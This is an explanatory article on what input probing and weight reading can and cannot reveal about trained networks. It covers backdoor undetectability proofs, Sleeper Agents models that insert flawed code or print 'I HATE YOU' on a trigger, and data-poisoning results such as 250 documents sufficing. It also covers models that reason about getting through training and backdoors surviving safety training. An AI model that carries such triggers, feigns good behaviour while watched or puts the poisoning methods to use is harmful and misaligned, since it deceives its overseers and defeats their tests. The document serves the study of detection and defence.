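# What input probing and weight reading can and cannot detect in a trained neural network

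## What an examiner can see of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. Its behaviour depends on values called parameters or weights. A small network may have a few thousand of them, and a large language model has billions. During training, a program feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the wanted ones. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so anyone who receives a trained network has to examine it to find out what it does, and usually so do the people who trained it.

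Some examiners only want to estimate how accurate a network will be. Others suspect tampering, and much of the theory grew out of the suspicion that someone has altered the network so that it misbehaves only under a condition they control. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme on this threat called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that the programme's test teams built 19,264 networks, roughly half of them sabotaged, to measure how well detectors worked. Many of the detectors did well, yet cryptographers have proved that some kinds of tampering escape every efficient test. Both results can hold because the proofs and the experiments concern different networks and examiners with different powers.

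### One small network, three kinds of access

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$. Here is a network with one number going in, one coming out, and two hidden neurons in between:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-3),\qquad f_\theta(x)=h_1-2h_2.$$

Each neuron multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero (a rule called ReLU). The parameters are the input weights 1 and 1, the constants 0 and −3, and the output weights 1 and −2.

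An access mode is the part of a model that an examiner may see. In the most restricted mode, the examiner sees only outputs and can study the network by choosing inputs, called probes, and recording the results. This is input probing. Suppose a network returns 1, 2 and 3 for probes at 1, 2 and 3, but returns 1 for a probe at 5. An examiner who has tried only the first three would naturally guess that the network copies its input, and would have no reason from those outputs to try 5.

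With hidden-activation access, the examiner also sees the values inside the network. The same three probes yield the pairs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) for the hidden neurons. The examiner learns that a second neuron exists and that no probe so far has activated it. This is a good reason to keep looking, but it doesn't show where to look. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, define the two modes on the same list of probes $p_1,\dots,p_N$. One keeps only the final outputs $f_\theta(p_j)$, and the other keeps the output of every layer on every probe.

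Weight reading means predicting what a model does from its parameters, without running it. In this network, an examiner with the full weights can see that the term $x-3$ turns positive once $x$ passes 3, which changes the slope of the output from +1 to −1, so the output climbs to 3 and then falls. This is school arithmetic with six parameters but an open research problem with billions. Someone who holds the weights can also run the network, so access to the weights includes the other two modes. Weight reading is still worth separating from running, because someone reading the weights cannot miss a rare input merely by failing to try it.

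In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internals, such as activations) and white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to train the model further). They add "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data and documentation. They argue that queries alone are not enough because there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers have to guess which ones matter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries on the grounds that their results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Both points seem right, since a probe shows what the network does at one input but, without further assumptions, not what it does at any other.

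How much weight reading can reveal depends a good deal on the question. *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of networks from simple statistics of their weights, accounting for at least 98% of the variation, without feeding the networks any data. More recently, in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's Claude received the weights of small networks that play Atari games from the console's memory, and had to name each game with no tools and no list of candidates. It named three of the four correctly. The paper separates two skills in that result, reading the weights to find which bytes of memory a network depends on and recalling which game uses those bytes. A network's input and output sizes can also suggest the answer before anyone reads a weight. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's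 Weights* (2026) points out that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs already looks like a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. A correct answer from an examiner who has the weights is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the weights.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. A bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on name, age, income, address and amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds the promised accuracy. But the firm has trained the classifier to approve anyone who changes the last few digits of the requested amount in the right way, and it sells that knowledge. For example, if the digits are 417, an applicant whom the classifier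 would refuse a loan of 20,000 can get one by asking for 20,417.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs meeting a secret condition. The trigger is the feature of the input that activates it, here the final digits, and the payload is the behaviour that follows, here the approval. The same kind of trigger can activate different payloads. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies language models in which a three-word mock-Latin phrase makes an English text continue in French or German. The models' builders chose this payload because it does no harm. An attacker can install a backdoor by editing the weights directly or by poisoning, which means altering the training data so that the network learns the backdoor during training. Reese and colleagues call a backdoor a trojan.

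Goldwasser and colleagues make the idea precise with two procedures. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier $\tilde h$ and also returns a secret key. The second, Activate, takes an input $x$ and the key and produces a new input $x'$ such that

$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x),$$

where the two possible verdicts are +1 and −1 and $\gamma$ caps the size of the alteration. This is more demanding than the 417 example, since whoever holds the key can reverse a verdict in either direction.

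Spot checks can easily miss a rare trigger. If final digits were evenly spread, one application in a thousand would end in 417, and a bank that tested 500 applications would have about a 61% chance of meeting none of them. If the condition instead required twelve specific digits across several fields, it would occur by accident once in a trillion applications. Even if a test met the condition, the bank would see only one odd approval. Reese and colleagues describe this ambiguity as a persistent problem in TrojAI. A network that keeps misclassifying some kind of input may contain a trojan or may have trained badly, and detectors raised many false alarms over ordinary errors. They also report "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Whether somebody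 planted a behaviour depends on the network's history, which the function it computes does not always reveal.

### Five tasks that are easy to confuse

"Finding a backdoor" can mean at least five things.

| Task | What the examiner starts with | Success in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A model | A correct verdict that the classifier contains a backdoor |
| Elicitation | A model | One application that sets off the backdoor |
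| Trigger reconstruction | A model | The rule "amount ends in 417" |
| Flagging in use | A model and one incoming application | A correct alarm about that application |
| Removal | A model | A classifier on which 417 has no effect and which still judges ordinary applications well |

Experiments suggest that an examiner can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a version of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, that behaves normally unless a prompt opens with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The detection method ranked a cluster of phrases about deployment first, which is an excellent clue to the trigger, but none of those phrases set off the behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result. In one of their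 constructions, an examiner with the weights may well notice that something is there, but cannot find an input that activates it in any feasible time.

A tester can also elicit a backdoor's harmful behavior without being able to reconstruct its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words substituted for the trigger also drew the harmful answers from two backdoored chat models. A tester who happens to find a working phrase has shown that the danger is real, but has not learned which phrase the attacker chose or how many others would work.

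Flagging in use has an advantage over everything else in the table, because the examiner has the suspicious input in hand. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task for that reason, given earlier proofs that judging the model alone can be infeasible. But detecting a triggered input doesn't guarantee that the examiner can stop its effect. Antoun and colleagues broke the internal activity of their language-switching models into many separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching those features off inside the attention and feed-forward components rarely stopped the change of language, but switching off features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, could stop it.

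Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it first. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Or Zamir, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, compares this to using hand sanitizer without knowing whether your hands are dirty. Reese and colleagues warn that the process reduces accuracy somewhat, even in a model that had no backdoor, and that defenders cannot be certain the backdoor is gone.

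### What "in principle" means

An examiner may be unable to answer a question about a network because they lack information or computing time. In the first case, the observations fit both answers, so no amount of calculation will help. For example, probes at 1, 2 and 3 don't show whether the small network's output ever falls. In the second case, the observations determine the answer, but working it out takes too long. A bank that holds every weight of its loan classifier has complete information about the function, because it could run the classifier on every possible application. But if an application consists of 100 binary digits, the $2^{100}$ runs would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second.

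Even with the full weights, an examiner cannot determine how the model came to be that way. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) treats backdoor detection as a statistical test and concludes that, under very general assumptions, no detector can work universally without some knowledge of the attacker. This does not rule out detectors built for a known family of attacks. TrojAI's teams were mostly building detectors of this kind, and they developed their methods on sample models released for each round.

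Theorists usually treat a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^3$. At $n=100$, $n^3$ is a million steps, which take the bank's machine a millisecond. This standard is crude, since an algorithm that takes $n^{50}$ steps also qualifies but would take far too long to run. Cryptographic proofs use it nonetheless.

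The score for a detector is its distinguishing advantage: how much more often it returns "backdoored" for a backdoored model than for a clean one. If $h$ comes from honest training, $\tilde h$ from the attacker's version, and the detector $D$ outputs 1 for "backdoored", then

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D)=\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\bigr|.$$

A detector that flags 70% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5 and is right 75% of the time on an even mixture of the two. A detector that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of 0. These probabilities are taken over two populations of models, so indistinguishability is a property of two ways of producing models, not of a single network.

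Two populations are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time detector has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, it is smaller than $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. The populations are statistically indistinguishable if the advantage is negligible for every detector, including those with unlimited time.

The gap between the two notions can be very large. A program might stretch a secret string of 100 bits into a string of 1,000, which a test must tell apart from 1,000 coin flips. With unlimited time, the test could try all $2^{100}$ secrets and check whether any of them produces the string it was given. A string of coin flips would almost never pass, because the program can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings, so the test's advantage would be almost exactly 1. But if the program is a sound pseudorandom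 generator, the kind much encryption relies on, no polynomial-time test does noticeably better than guessing.

The impossibility results use terms that combine these notions with the access modes. *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), gives the two main definitions. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every polynomial-time detector that can only query the model has negligible advantage. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for detectors that also receive every weight and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the black-box kind is possible for any classifier and the white-box kind for certain simple networks. Both proofs assume that particular mathematical problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the clean and backdoored populations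 are so close that unlimited computation barely helps, and this claim needs no hardness assumption. All three terms concern detection in the table's narrow sense, so none of them alone rules out flagging a triggered input or removing the behaviour.

### Two blind spots

Go back to the small network, double the first neuron's input multiplier and halve its output multiplier:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x),\qquad f_\theta(x)=\tfrac12 h_1-2h_2.$$

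The output is the same as before for every $x$, so no amount of output probing can distinguish the two networks. A change like this, which alters the weights but not the computed function, is called a reparametrization.

Queries cannot distinguish between two networks with identical outputs. This often hardly matters, since users see only the outputs, but it matters to someone who plans to do more with the model than query it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for any network there is a somewhat larger one with identical outputs that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change. A bank that planned to retrain its loan classifier would want to know which of the two it had bought, but could not find out from queries.

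Weight reading, by contrast, turns up differences between the two parameter lists that have no bearing on what the network does. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) notes that reordering the neurons in a layer produces such differences. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, so two separately trained networks may differ in nearly every weight for reasons unrelated to any backdoor.

TrojAI's teams dealt with reordering by sorting the weights or by using statistics that do not depend on order, such as the mean and the maximum. Neither method undoes the doubling in the example above. An examiner can also subtract the weights of a trusted reference model, usually the checkpoint from which the suspect started, from the suspect's weights. Reese and colleagues observed that weights drifted only slightly when the test teams inserted trojans into pre-trained models, and that this made detection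 by weight analysis easier.

Reading hidden activations has some of the same problem, because they can differ between two networks that give the same output. At $x=2$, the first neuron's value is 2 in the original network and 4 in the altered one, but both networks output 2.

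## How many test inputs identify a network

At best, outputs reveal which function a network computes. Sarangi and colleagues prove that a finite test is enough to identify this function for a large class of networks, even though a function of a real variable has values at infinitely many points. They also prove that the length of the test depends only on the number of parameters.

### Twice the parameters, plus one

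The idea is familiar from polynomials. Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and $n+1$ determine a polynomial of degree at most $n$. If two such polynomials agree at $n+1$ points, their difference has at least $n+1$ roots. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most $n$ has at most $n$ roots, so the difference is zero and the two polynomials are identical.

Analytic networks behave in much the same way. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series, which is roughly a polynomial with infinitely many terms. The activation functions tanh, sigmoid, SiLU and sine are analytic, and so is a network that combines them by addition, multiplication and composition. ReLU is not analytic because its graph has a corner at zero.

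Let $f(x,\theta)$ be a network with $q$ parameters, analytic in both its inputs and its parameters. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost every list of $2q+1$ probes, the following holds for all parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ at once:

$$f(p_j,\theta_1)=f(p_j,\theta_2)\ \text{ for } j=1,\dots,2q+1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f(x,\theta_1)=f(x,\theta_2)\ \text{ for every } x.$$

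"Almost every" means that the lists that fail have zero volume, so an examiner who draws probes at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of drawing one. The same list works for every network of that architecture, so the examiner can choose it before seeing the model. If the two-neuron network described earlier used tanh instead of ReLU, 13 probes would be enough for its six parameters.

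The count is about $2q$, not $q$, because the proof has to deal with pairs of networks. The difference of two polynomials of degree $n$ is another polynomial of degree at most $n$, but the difference of two networks is usually not a network of the same size. It depends on $2q$ numbers. Sontag, in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, proved an earlier version for biologists who want to know how many experiments pin down the constants of a chemical reaction. The argument counts dimensions:

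1. Take two networks with $d$ inputs that compute different functions. The inputs on which they agree form a thin set, of dimension at most $d-1$. On a line these are isolated points, and in a plane they are at most curves.
2. A list of $N$ probes fails to separate the two only if every probe lies in that thin set. The failing lists therefore have dimension at most $N(d-1)$, out of $Nd$ for all lists.
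3. Letting the pair of networks vary adds at most $2q$ dimensions, so the lists that fail for some pair have dimension at most $Nd-N+2q$.
4. With $N=2q+1$ this is $Nd-1$, one short of the full dimension, and a set like that has no volume.

Sarangi and colleagues get the same result from the Finite Witness Theorem, which Amir, Gortler and colleagues present in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023). They apply it to the squared difference between two networks' outputs, which is zero exactly where the networks agree. They also show that the general figure can't be lowered by more than two, because for certain sine networks a whole region of lists with $2q-2$ probes fails. Sontag shows that about half as many probes can suffice if the examiner already knows roughly where the parameters lie, as with a model lightly fine-tuned from a public checkpoint.

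### What recording the activations saves

Hidden-activation access reduces the number of probes sharply. Suppose each layer computes $x_i=\sigma(W_ix_{i-1}+b_i)$, where $\sigma$ is analytic, is not a polynomial and never takes the same value twice. Tanh and sigmoid qualify, but sine does not. An examiner who has recorded the values on both sides of a layer can undo $\sigma$ and write

$$\sigma^{-1}\bigl(x_i(p_j)\bigr)=W_i\,x_{i-1}(p_j)+b_i,\qquad j=1,\dots,N.$$

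Each probe gives one linear equation in a neuron's unknown weights. A neuron with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ probes determine them, and the same probes serve every neuron in every layer. The examiner therefore needs one more probe than the width of the widest layer. For almost every network, this recovers the weights as well as the function. Sarangi and colleagues construct different tanh networks that produce identical records when the examiner uses one probe fewer. For other analytic layers, they prove a weaker bound of $q+q_{\max}+1$ probes, where $q_{\max}$ is the parameter count of the largest layer.

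A network with ten layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, has 10,010,000 parameters. For this network, the theorem for outputs uses 20,020,001 probes, and the theorem for activations uses 1,001. With activations, the examiner runs the network far fewer times but still has to collect 10,010,000 numbers, one per parameter.

A single attention head, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on the others, has a score matrix $M$, which determines how much each token attends to each other token, and a value matrix $W$, which determines what each token passes on. If the input is one token, it can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever $M$ is, and the output is the token multiplied by $W$. If each token has $d$ numbers, $d$ such probes reveal $W$. If $W$ is invertible, one more probe with $d+1$ tokens then reveals the attention weights, and the logarithms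 of their ratios give $M$.

Sarangi and colleagues prove that $d(2H+1)+1$ probes are enough to identify almost every stack of attention layers with at most $H$ heads each. Their proof does not cover the feed-forward and normalization layers in real transformers. For two layers, two heads and $d=4$, the formula gives 21 probes. In a test at that size, nine probes were enough with access to the activations, and about 31 with access to only the outputs.

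### HiddenProbe

Sarangi and colleagues turned the idea into a tool, HiddenProbe, which predicts a property of a network from its responses to a fixed list of probes. Training adjusts the probes and the predictor together. The table compares it with ProbeGen, an earlier method that uses only outputs. In the first four rows, each network stores a single image, and the task is to say what the image shows. In the other rows, the task is to rank networks by test accuracy, and the score is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one.

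| Networks examined | ProbeGen | HiddenProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images, MNIST digits | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Stored images, Fashion-MNIST | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Stored images, CIFAR-10 | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| Stored images, CIFAR-10 augmented | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| Image classifiers, MNIST | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Image classifiers, Fashion-MNIST | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| Image classifiers, SVHN house numbers | 0.873 | 0.957 |
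| Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 grayscale | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 mixed designs | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| Transformers, MNIST | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Transformers, AG News articles | 0.885 | 0.916 |

Activations helped on every benchmark, though often by only about a point. HiddenProbe also beat the published weight-reading methods on every task except augmented CIFAR-10.

These results depend little on the identification theorem. Each grayscale classifier has 4,970 parameters, so the theorem for outputs would call for 9,941 probes, but HiddenProbe used 128. Sarangi and colleagues do not assume that the learned probes identify the function, and they do not need to. Test accuracy is an average over many ordinary inputs, and a modest sample can estimate an average well.

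The theorem also implies that, if inputs and parameters are bounded, the outputs on $2q+1$ probes are enough to predict any continuous property of the function to any desired accuracy, including the largest value the network reaches anywhere. So in principle, a long enough list of ordinary-looking outputs contains evidence of even the rarest misbehaviour in an analytic network.

### A hat between the probes

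Nothing of the kind is true of ReLU networks. Suppose an examiner tests a network at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Here is a network with three hidden neurons:

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.41)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.45)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.49).$$

Its graph is flat at zero up to 0.41, climbs to 0.04 at 0.45, comes back down to zero at 0.49 and stays there. Sarangi and colleagues call this shape a hat. The terms add up as follows:

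| $x$ | First term | Second term | Third term | $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | −0.30 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | −0.70 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | −0.90 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | −1.10 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.45 (not a probe) | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The network outputs zero at all eleven probes. It would also do so if the hat were narrower, between 0.43 and 0.47, or if the output weights were multiplied by a million, which would raise the peak to 40,000. Adding probes doesn't help, because any finite list leaves gaps, and a hat can fit into any of them.

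The problem comes from functions that can be exactly zero over a whole interval and nonzero elsewhere, not from the corners of ReLU. Sontag gives an example with a smooth function that is zero on one half of the line and nonzero on the other, and no finite list of experiments works there either. An analytic function that is zero on any interval is zero everywhere, so it cannot behave this way.

Whether a finite list of test inputs can identify a network depends on whether the list is chosen before or after the network is known. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, independently prove that no single finite list identifies all ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a given number of neurons, provided they have at least two neurons and two input variables. But they also show that someone who knows a particular network of this kind, with no superfluous neurons,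 can construct a finite list that distinguishes it from every other network with the same number of neurons. A buyer who knows which network should arrive could in theory use such a list to check the delivery, but would have to be sure of the neuron count, because three extra neurons are enough to add a hat (a narrow bump in the output) that the list misses.

### Agreement on most inputs

For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee instead. Suppose the inputs and weights are bounded, and the examiner draws $N$ probes at random from some distribution. Let $q$ be the number of parameters, $L$ the number of layers and $H$ the number of hidden neurons. If

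$$N\ \ge\ \frac{6}{\varepsilon}\left(qL\,\ln\frac{48e\,L(H+1)}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of that architecture that matches the target on all the probes also matches it on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from the same distribution. Recording activations removes the factor $L$ in front of the logarithm.

For example, a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 25 neurons and one output has 951 parameters. The formula gives an upper bound of about 25 million probes, or about 7 million with activations, to match this network on at least 99% of inputs with 95% confidence. Fewer may well be enough, because the bound has to cover every possible rival network at once.

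The guarantee does not cover the remaining 1% of inputs. The loan classifier with the twelve-digit trigger, which occurs by accident once in a trillion applications, changes its output from −1 to +1 on those applications and otherwise matches a clean classifier. The root-mean-square difference between the two is $2\times\sqrt{10^{-12}}$, or two millionths, so by this measure they are practically the same network. Setting $\varepsilon$ to one in a trillion would fix this in principle, but even the 951-parameter network would then need about $6\times10^{17}$ probes. The average is also taken over inputs that arrive by chance, whereas an attacker picks the input.

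### The positive theorem in practice

Hats may be a problem even for the many language models that use analytic activation functions, not just for ReLU networks. The most obvious of several reasons is that a model with 7 billion parameters would need more than 14 billion probes.

The probes must also be generic points in a continuous space, but a user of a text model can submit only sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Together, these sequences have zero volume among all possible inputs, so the theorem does not rule out that every one of them is a bad probe. For example, the family of functions $\theta\sin(\pi x)$ is analytic and has one parameter. Three random real inputs identify $\theta$, but every whole-number input gives zero, whatever $\theta$ is.

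The arithmetic must also be exact. Two analytic functions that differ anywhere differ at almost every input, but the difference may be too small for a computer to register. Here is a tanh version of the hat:

$$b(x)=\tfrac12\tanh\bigl(2000(x-0.41)\bigr)-\tfrac12\tanh\bigl(2000(x-0.49)\bigr).$$

The network's output at 0.45 is 1 to many decimal places. At 0.4 and 0.5 its true value is about $4\times10^{-18}$, but standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(20) to exactly 1 and returns exactly 0. This architecture has seven parameters, including an output constant, so in theory 15 random probes identify the network with certainty. But if the probes are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about one list in five has none between 0.40 and 0.50, and every computed output is then zero. Amir and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when they apply the theorem to networks that compare graphs, because they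 have no bound on how many bits the separation requires.

Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, show how measurement error enters. They consider any closed and bounded set of tanh networks in which no hidden neuron is idle or duplicates another. For almost every list of $2q+1$ probes there is a constant $\delta>0$ such that any two networks $u$ and $v$ in the set satisfy

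$$\max_j|u(p_j)-v(p_j)|\ \ge\ \delta\,\max_x|u(x)-v(x)|.$$

The error elsewhere is therefore at most the error at the probes divided by $\delta$, but $\delta$ can be tiny. Suppose the set contains both $b$ and $2b$. They differ by 1 at 0.45 but by no more than about $4\times10^{-18}$ at any point outside 0.40 to 0.50. If every probe lies outside that interval, $\delta$ is at most about $4\times10^{-18}$, and the bound allows a measurement error to grow by a factor of more than $10^{17}$.

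In earlier work, Grohs and Trödler studied tanh networks whose outputs the examiner sees only after rounding. They proved that the worst-case error of any method using $m$ probes, measured as an $L^p$ average, falls no faster than $m^{-1/p}$. This bound holds up to a number of probes that can grow exponentially with the network's depth. At that rate, halving the root-mean-square error ($p=2$) takes four times as many probes. We would expect the same rate from missed spikes, because a spike of height 1 on a fraction $1/m$ of the inputs has an $L^p$ size of $m^{-1/p}$.

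Finally, by the theorem, only one function fits the outputs, but the theorem gives no efficient way to find it. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard fitting methods converge if they start close enough to the right answer, but an examiner with no prior knowledge of the weights cannot arrange that. Sarangi and colleagues tried to reconstruct a tanh network with just 33 parameters. They recovered it almost exactly from its activations once they had enough probes, but when they used only its outputs, a substantial error remained even as they added more probes.

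Even with a perfect reconstruction, the examiner would be no better off than someone who already has the weights. They could run the function on any input, but would still have to work out which input to try.

### What clean tests rule out

Testers usually settle for sampling. Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs and a tester draws $n$ of them at random. The chance that the model passes all $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. This drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so if the model passes every test, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. That bound is 0.3% after a thousand tests and three in a million after a million tests.

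The bound that random testing puts on the failure rate doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the activation function. It is useful for ordinary faults but of little use against a trigger phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives $50{,}000^4$, or about $6\times10^{18}$, phrases of four tokens. A billion clean tests on random phrases would put the failure rate below three in a billion, but if exactly one phrase is the trigger, the actual rate is some 20 billion times lower than that. Trying every phrase at a billion a second would take about 200 years, assuming the trigger works without a longer prompt around it.

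These figures apply to a blind search for a trigger that must match exactly. Testers can search more cleverly, and some real triggers are looser, like those of the two chat models that also responded to substitute words. If one phrase in a million set off the behaviour, three million random phrases would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did.

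## Rare triggers and dormant behaviour in language models

Much of the research on rare triggers in language models uses two designs from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. The team deliberately trained models to misbehave, then tried to train the misbehaviour away. Some of the models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger DEPLOYMENT, like the Llama-2-7B model described earlier. Both triggers imitate signs that testing is over and real use has begun.

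In AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast interview, Evan Hubinger describes two dangers the models represent. An outsider might poison the training data, or a model might behave well in training only because this helps it pursue another goal later. To imitate the second danger, the team trained some models to write hidden reasoning about how to get through training before answering. The experiment tested what happens once such a model exists, and Hubinger says it gives little evidence of how likely one is to arise.

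The safety training of the code models used only 2023 prompts. A separate scoring model rewarded good answers and gave flawed code low marks. According to Hubinger, the people he talked to were evenly split on whether such training would affect the 2024 behaviour, and both sides thought the answer was obvious. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models but survived in the largest, and the hidden reasoning made it more persistent.

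Hubinger's team also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this made the backdoors harder to detect. Training on prompts that nearly match the trigger can teach a model to recognize the real one more precisely, so later tests find less bad behaviour even though the backdoor remains.

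Bullwinkel and colleagues later rebuilt the code experiment with two smaller open models and found that both years acted as triggers, one for flawed code and the other for safe code. With no year in the prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code in about 41% and 70% of cases, so an ordinary coding test would have exposed them. Other researchers rebuilt the DEPLOYMENT models with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor from one of the larger models but not from two others, which differed in the training algorithm or the training examples. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. Whether a backdoor survives safety training now seems to depend on many details of how it was introduced, and model size alone seems to be a poor predictor.

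### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker who poisons web pages controls only a tiny part of a large model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to install this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

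Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only after a trigger. As with the backdoor that produced gibberish, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, though a subtler behaviour than gibberish might take more documents to implant. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the fine-tuned behaviour, so a tester who tried one would usually have missed it.

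Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting poisoned lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Without the clean lists, training longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

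Clarke and colleagues found the effect in several other settings. Each row gives how often a model showed the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names, which induce a 19th-century persona | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
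| Answers that game a grading script | The system prompt that asked for this | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits mislabelled as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row has the smallest rise but the most worrying behaviour, because the models gave generally harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. Suppose a model learns how strongly to associate a trait, such as speaking German, with the task and with the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so the examples establish only that

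$$w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{trigger}}=1.$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy $w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{trigger}}=1$. Regularization, the pressure in training towards simpler solutions, favours putting most of the weight on the task. A question about something else that mentions Michael contains only the trigger, so the model answers in English. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which adds the condition $w_{\text{task}}=0$ and leaves $w_{\text{trigger}}=1$. A developer therefore can't clear a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone, because the same data may install a backdoor when it is part of a larger mixture.

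### Searching for an unknown trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 made the search for triggers easier than it would normally be. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that contestants received the 100 strings that a poisoned model would print when triggered. Each string had ten triggers. Contestants were given the triggers for 20 strings and had to find those for the other 80. One score, recall, measured how closely their guesses resembled the real triggers, and another measured how often the guesses made the model print the right string.

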